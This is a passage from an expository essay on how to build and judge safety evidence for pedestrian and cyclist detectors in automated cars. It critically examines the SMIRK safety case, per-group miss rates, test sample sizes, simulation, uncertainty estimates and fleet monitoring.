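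Any detection figure would also depend on the test images and the matching rule, as Feifel and colleagues' results show. If a law fixed one dataset and one overlap threshold, manufacturers would optimise for them, perhaps at the expense of people who are missing from the dataset. Requiring a detection figure would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the sensors detected the woman in time.

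But outcomes take a long time to measure. Waymo estimates that human drivers have an injury crash with a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. A new system would have to drive about 8.7 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. For crashes with cyclists, it would have to drive 12.5 million. An authority has to decide on approval before a system has driven that far, so it relies largely on the manufacturer's argument and on indirect evidence such as detection tests.

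A system might be safer than human drivers on average, because it never speeds or drives drunk, but still miss cyclists on unlit roads more often than a careful driver would. Under the UN regulation, an authority could reject a safety case with this gap, but it has no common figure on which to base that decision, and another country's authority might accept the same case. Countries that apply the regulation generally recognise each other's approvals, so the more lenient decision could allow the vehicle on roads in both countries.

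The International Automobile Federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. A reasonable next step would be to require common measurements without a common pass mark. Manufacturers would report miss rates and calibration errors separately for pedestrians, cyclists and children, by distance and lighting, and state how many people each figure is based on. They could still argue that another sensor or a lower speed makes up for a weak result, and authorities could compare that argument with those made for other vehicles.

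## Building the safety evidence for a pedestrian or cyclist detector

The rules leave it to the manufacturer to set a detector's limits, so the manufacturer has to defend them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feifel (2025), in a dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection, stresses that this evidence must be verifiable. Outsiders can seldom check it because complete safety cases for such systems are rarely public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

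### SMIRK, from two hazards to six limits

SMIRK has a radar and one forward camera, and it runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects something that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly filter checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image patch and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar patches well, so the system treats a patch with a large reconstruction error as unfamiliar and rejects it. If the patch passes and a last check finds nothing physically impossible, such as a flying pedestrian, the car brakes as hard as it can.

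Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain very small so they could complete the argument. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no cyclists or other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

The argument's structure follows *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York. The method divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument and the evidence for it, and the whole case needs 34 items, including documents, the datasets and the trained network.

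The team identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, which is probably fatal but leaves the driver a chance to brake. Or it might brake when nothing is there, which can also be fatal and which the driver can't counteract. The team used these hazards to derive limits on missed detections, false detections, consecutive misses, position error and processing speed. The table gives the main results on the verification images, which the developers had not used in training.

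| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

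SMIRK's largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. It produced more false boxes than allowed without the filter. Adding the filter brought false boxes within the limit, but SMIRK then missed 18 times as many people at close range. It also exceeded the written limit on consecutive misses, and passed only because the test used a looser limit.

The 93% limit has a weak basis. It comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues confirmed that SMIRK could meet it, but that does not show that meeting it makes the car safe. They also divided the correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%.

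### Whom SMIRK missed

The data requirements covered relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images had to show people at 10 to 100 metres, from every angle and at every speed up to a run, and no bounding box could be more than 10% larger than necessary. Scripts generated images to meet these requirements, placing each of eight simulated people in 616 scenarios. Three of the eight appeared only in the verification images: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker.

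With the filter added, SMIRK missed the woman in 87 images instead of 74, and the construction worker in 2,600 instead of 54. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If the worker's images had the same mix of distances as the others, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of those within 50 metres, above the 7% limit that it met on average. The filter was trained on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably rejected his work clothes as unfamiliar.

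The detector also did poorly on people at the edge of the image, missing them in 165 of 1,031 images (16%) even without the filter. The total number of misses within 50 metres was also 165, so these were probably the same images. A limit for each group would have exposed both problems.

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car braked in all of them, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original 16 m/s (58 km/h). This still counted as a pass because the test required only that the car begin to brake.

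### Pedestrians at a crossing

Many of SMIRK's requirements come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020). They considered a car that has a stereo camera and drives in British cities by day. They began with one requirement for the whole car, that it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and from this worked out requirements for the detector. From 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it, locate them to within 50 cm, and miss each person in at most one frame in five.

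The 50-metre requirement assumes comfortable braking from 60 km/h on a damp road, with the car losing about 20 km/h each second. By the stopping formula used earlier, the car needs about 25 metres to brake, plus 8 metres for a half-second delay. The remaining 17 metres leave roughly another second at full speed to confirm a detection. The limits on missed detections and position error rest more on judgement. A later step in the car's software ignores changes that last a single frame, and the team considered 50 cm a sufficient margin.

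Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public dataset, JAAD, against their data requirements, and it failed several. It had no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians or people with umbrellas, and most of the people in it were much closer than 50 metres. Their detector's log-average miss rate was 8% for unobstructed people 100 to 200 pixels tall, but 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an adult at 50 metres is 51 pixels tall, so the detector was weakest at the distance where the car has to decide.

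This negative result is arguably more useful than SMIRK's pass. The engineers learned from the requirements which images to collect, whereas SMIRK's scripts could generate any images the requirements specified.

### From a crash target to a miss rate

Neither team calculated how many crashes its limits would allow. *The missing link* provides a way to do so by splitting the crash rate into three factors:

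crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × chance of a dangerous run of misses × chance that such a run causes a crash

Its example is the stopped car described earlier, where a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames at 10 frames a second. The detector uses lidar, and the team measured its miss rate per frame and used the upper end of the 99% confidence interval.

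| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. The detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes, so their disproportionate share of the risk comes entirely from having tested only 67 crowded frames. In this kind of safety case, testing more images can lower the calculated risk even if the detector stays the same.

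The final bound is 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or one per 126 hours of driving. That is far too weak to support a claim of safety, and it assumes that misses are independent. *The missing link* acknowledges that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated average.

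The same calculation works for pedestrians. Human drivers have an injury crash with a pedestrian about once every 4.7 million kilometres, by Waymo's estimate. Suppose a manufacturer allows missed detections to cause a tenth as many of these crashes per kilometre, and the car meets a pedestrian it would hit without braking once every 100 kilometres. The detector may then fail in about 2 of every million of these encounters. If failure means missing the person in five particular frames in a row, and misses are independent, a miss rate of 7% per frame is low enough. But if 90% of misses are followed by a miss in the next frame, the limit falls to about 0.0003%.

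*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a similar method for a detector of airport signs in an emergency braking system for aircraft. It sets how many detections in a sequence the system needs to confirm a sign, then derives the miss rate per image that keeps the chance of failing to confirm a sign below the safety target. For pedestrians, the engineer would also have to measure how strongly misses persist from one image to the next.

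### Why average precision is a poor target

Average precision does not fit into this calculation because it combines results over all score thresholds, while a car that discards low-scoring boxes uses only one. It also combines misses with false alarms, which have different consequences, and does not measure how long misses last. The AMLAS guidance warns that systems built around a single measure can pass their tests and still behave in unintended ways.

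Nor does average precision take account of where people are. A detector that misses five people on a distant pavement can score the same as one that misses five people in the car's lane. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented in 2020, makes the general criticism that existing metrics ignore how critical each object is. One remedy is to give every person a weight w for the danger they are in:

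weighted miss rate = sum of w over missed people / sum of w over all people

The weights can simply be 1 inside a danger zone and 0 outside it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses such a rule for vehicles, treating a miss as hazardous only in a marked region ahead of the car.

A fixed zone works less well for pedestrians, who can turn or stop abruptly. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s and the area the car could reach in the same time. A pedestrian is critical if the two areas overlap, as is anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. The researchers compared this measure with older ones on pedestrians in simulated crashes.

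| Measure | Share of flagged pedestrians who were critical | Share of critical pedestrians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 99% | 3% |
| Time to accident | 9% | 97% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 61% | 28% |
| New measure | 96% | 45% |

The F1 score, which combines the two columns, is 0.57 for the new measure and 0.39 for the best older one. (The new measure's figures imply 0.61.) The new measure still fails to flag 55% of the critical pedestrians. If an engineer gave weight only to flagged people, a detector could miss all the others without affecting its score. The comparison may also favour the new measure, because one of the two methods for labelling people as critical, like the measure itself, draws a zone around everywhere a pedestrian could walk.

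Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict which road users are critical. It reached an F1 score of 0.94 across all classes, but they chose the decision threshold using the test data. They did not report a result for cyclists alone.

For a safety case, it seems better to report the unweighted miss rate for everyone within stopping distance alongside a weighted rate, so that every missed person in that range is still counted even if the weights are poorly chosen.

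### How many encounters a test needs

If a detector has a true miss rate m, the chance that it finds everyone in n independent encounters is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

To show a miss rate below 0.1%, an engineer therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Each miss raises the number.

| Misses observed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
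|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The engineer has to set the number of encounters before the test begins. Extending the test after each miss until the result looks good enough gives the detector several chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

A single result for all conditions is not enough, as SMIRK's construction worker shows. Two classes, four distance bands, three kinds of light and three levels of occlusion make 72 combinations, which require 216,000 encounters at 3,000 each. If the car passes through all four distance bands on each approach, the same encounter can count once in each band, which reduces the total to 54,000. If the engineer has only 3,000 encounters, spread evenly over the 18 combinations of class, light and occlusion, the limit for each combination is 1.8%.

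Even these numbers are only enough for each claim taken separately. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1% in all 72 combinations, about four would pass by chance. Having 95% confidence in all 72 claims at once requires about 7,300 encounters per combination.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes standard groups for sorting recordings, such as night, glare, small pedestrians and dense crowds, and a prototype that assigns images to them automatically. The prototype recognises night from the average brightness and the share of dark pixels, motion blur from a lack of sharp edges, and crowds from the number of detected people. Identifying crowds this way is risky if the count comes from the detector under test, because missing most of a crowd would move the image into an easier group.

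### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand tests

Counting frames instead of encounters overstates the size of a test, just as it does in calibration. If k frames show the same person and the correlation between their results is ρ, they are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent frames. With 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With no correlation it would be 100, and with perfect correlation one.

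SMIRK's verification data contain 202,712 images with a pedestrian, but these come from 1,848 scenarios with three simulated people. Treating each image as a separate sample makes the measured miss rate look precise to a few hundredths of a percentage point. But a claim about people in general must account for differences in clothing and body shape, and for that the sample size is three. Detecting all three people would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detector misses fewer than 63% of people.

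The right unit for counting independent evidence therefore depends on the cause of the miss. If the cause is noise in a single image, frames may be nearly independent. If a parked car blocks the view, the unit is the encounter. If the cause is unusual clothing or a wheelchair, the unit is the person, so driving past the same wheelchair user several times does not replace testing with several wheelchair users. If glare on one street causes the misses, even results for different people on that street are not independent.

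Reusing the test data creates another dependence. If engineers try ten versions of a detector on the same verification images and keep the best, that version's result is partly luck. Borg and colleagues reduced this problem by using separate images for verification and having a company that had not helped develop the network run it.

### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation can produce 3,000 half-hidden cyclists at night without endangering anyone. It is most useful for calculating consequences. For example, *The missing link* used simulation to find how long braking must be interrupted to cause a crash. Engineers can similarly insert missed detections into a simulated drive and measure how often the car hits a pedestrian.

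Testing can also cover combinations of position and speed systematically. SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed. Borg and colleagues chose 25 that together include every pair of values for any two of these factors. This catches a failure that depends on two factors, such as one that occurs whenever a child is far away, but can miss a failure that depends on three, such as one that occurs only when the child is also running.

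Appearance is harder to simulate. SMIRK's simulated world contains only the objects that somebody adds, so there was almost nothing that the detector might mistake for a person. The team had to add cylinders to the training images before the detector could reliably distinguish people from simple shapes. A real road has thousands of kinds of post, sign and shadow. All the simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and every other object had the signature of a simple sphere. Some of the same researchers had earlier run very similar tests in two simulators and obtained considerably different results.

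Suppose a detector misses no one in 100,000 simulated encounters and no one in 300 real ones. The first result shows a miss rate below 0.003% in the simulator, and the second a rate below 1% on the road. An engineer can't average the two, but can compare simulated and real miss rates where real data are plentiful, such as for pedestrians by day. Close agreement gives some support to the simulated results for cyclists at night, but only if the simulator reproduces headlights, reflections and bicycle frames as well as it does daylight.

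### Uncertainty estimates as evidence

SMIRK's anomaly filter is a simple uncertainty estimate, and its results show that how the system responds to uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. When the filter flags something as unfamiliar, the system does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. In a driverless car, the same response would mean ignoring any person the filter flags. Slowing down would be safer, but the car would then slow for every unfamiliar object.

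To judge a warning that slows the car, an engineer needs to know how often it accompanies a miss:

remaining harm = miss rate × (1 − share of misses with a warning × share of harm that slowing prevents)

The remaining harm equals that of 0.52 misses per 1,000 encounters if the detector misses one person in 1,000, the warning comes in time for 60% of those misses, and slowing prevents 80% of the harm in those cases. Measuring the 60% is difficult because collecting 100 misses takes about 100,000 encounters, and even then the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

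A planner can also use the estimate directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, Fu and Chen (2026) use camera images to predict a risk score for each object over the next eight time steps. They then use conformal calibration to divide the scores into three ranges. If the calibrated error is 0.3, a score of at least 0.7 means "risk", a score of at most 0.3 means "no risk", and a score in between is ambiguous. The middle range keeps a braking alert from flickering on and off, and the method reduced needless alerts.

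Fu and Chen calibrate separately for hazards from occlusion, obstacles, collisions and interaction with other road users. These hazard types group pedestrians with vehicles, so the coverage guarantees do not apply to pedestrians alone. The data come from about 1,000 simulated scenarios, and only a tenth of those were used for calibration.

The third use is to set an upper limit on the remaining risk. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, developed "uncertainty wrappers" for this. A wrapper is a separate model that groups situations by factors such as darkness or rain and gives each group an upper confidence limit on the network's error rate. If the detector missed 80 of 1,000 people on unlit roads in held-out data, the wrapper would output an upper limit of nearly 10% on the miss rate whenever the car is on such a road.

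This works even when the detector returns no box, because the wrapper uses only the conditions. With a 2% prior chance of a person and a 10% miss rate, the earlier formula for an empty output gives a 0.2% chance that someone is there, which is about the level at which slowing slightly becomes worthwhile. But the wrapper gives the same figure for everyone in the group, so it would not show that the detector misses wheelchair users more often.

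Each use needs its own evidence, with separate results for pedestrians and for cyclists.

| Use | What the manufacturer has to show for each class |
|---|---|
| Warning that slows the car | How many misses it accompanies early enough, and how often it slows the car needlessly |
| Input to the planner | How many boxes with scores near the braking threshold are real people, and how many of all people, including missed ones, lie inside the stated position intervals |
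| Limit on remaining risk | An upper confidence limit on the miss rate in each group of conditions |

The results should come from people and places not used in training or calibration, and from the software version that runs in the car. Where there is enough data, children should have separate results too. If there are too few cyclists in the data to set a useful limit, the manufacturer should not use the pedestrian figure for them. Until it has more data, it can use a pessimistic value, which will make the car slower around cyclists.

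### Monitoring after release

A fleet soon records more encounters with pedestrians and cyclists than any test programme. If 1,000 cars each pass 20 pedestrians close to their path every day, the fleet records 20,000 encounters daily. Nobody has labelled these recordings, but software can use later frames to find people the detector missed in earlier ones. For example, if a car first detects a cyclist at 15 metres, the software can trace the cyclist back through the earlier images and find how long the detector missed them.

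This method finds late detections but not people whom the car never detected. Those people are found only if a driver intervenes, another sensor detects them or the car hits them. A manufacturer of camera-only cars could fit lidar to a small part of its fleet to check for missed people. The manufacturer also needs complete crash records, which were missing in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

The safety case should state in advance what result would disprove it. If the claimed miss rate is one in 1,000, we would expect about three misses in 3,000 encounters. If that rate is correct, eight or more misses would occur only about 1% of the time, so eight misses could trigger an investigation and a lower speed limit in the conditions concerned.

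After a software update, encounters recorded with the old software no longer count directly as evidence. Engineers can run the new detector on the old recordings and compare the misses. In the structure of *The missing link*, a new detector changes only the measured miss rates per frame, and engineers calculate the higher-level limits from those rates. But the recordings can't show how the updated car would have driven, so testing that requires simulation or new road tests.

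### Safety cases written to persuade

A common objection to safety cases is that the company seeking approval also writes the argument. It chooses the claims, limits and evidence, and has little reason to look for a result that would stop the sale. SMIRK was not for sale, but its safety case has some of the same weaknesses. The test used a looser limit on runs of misses than the written one, a collision at nearly full speed counted as a pass, and the repeated misses of one man were hidden in an average.

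The objection is strongest where only the manufacturer can see the data. Readers can find SMIRK's problems because Borg and colleagues published their requirements along with detailed counts. Even in this research project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and a company with cars on the road has more to lose.

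Replacing the safety case with a bare test score would not solve this, because the score involves the same choices and leaves most of them unstated. It would help more to set the limits before testing, give an independent team its own test data, and require counts for each group of people. Some assurance researchers also ask assessors to search for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false, and an assessor of SMIRK could have started that search with the construction worker.
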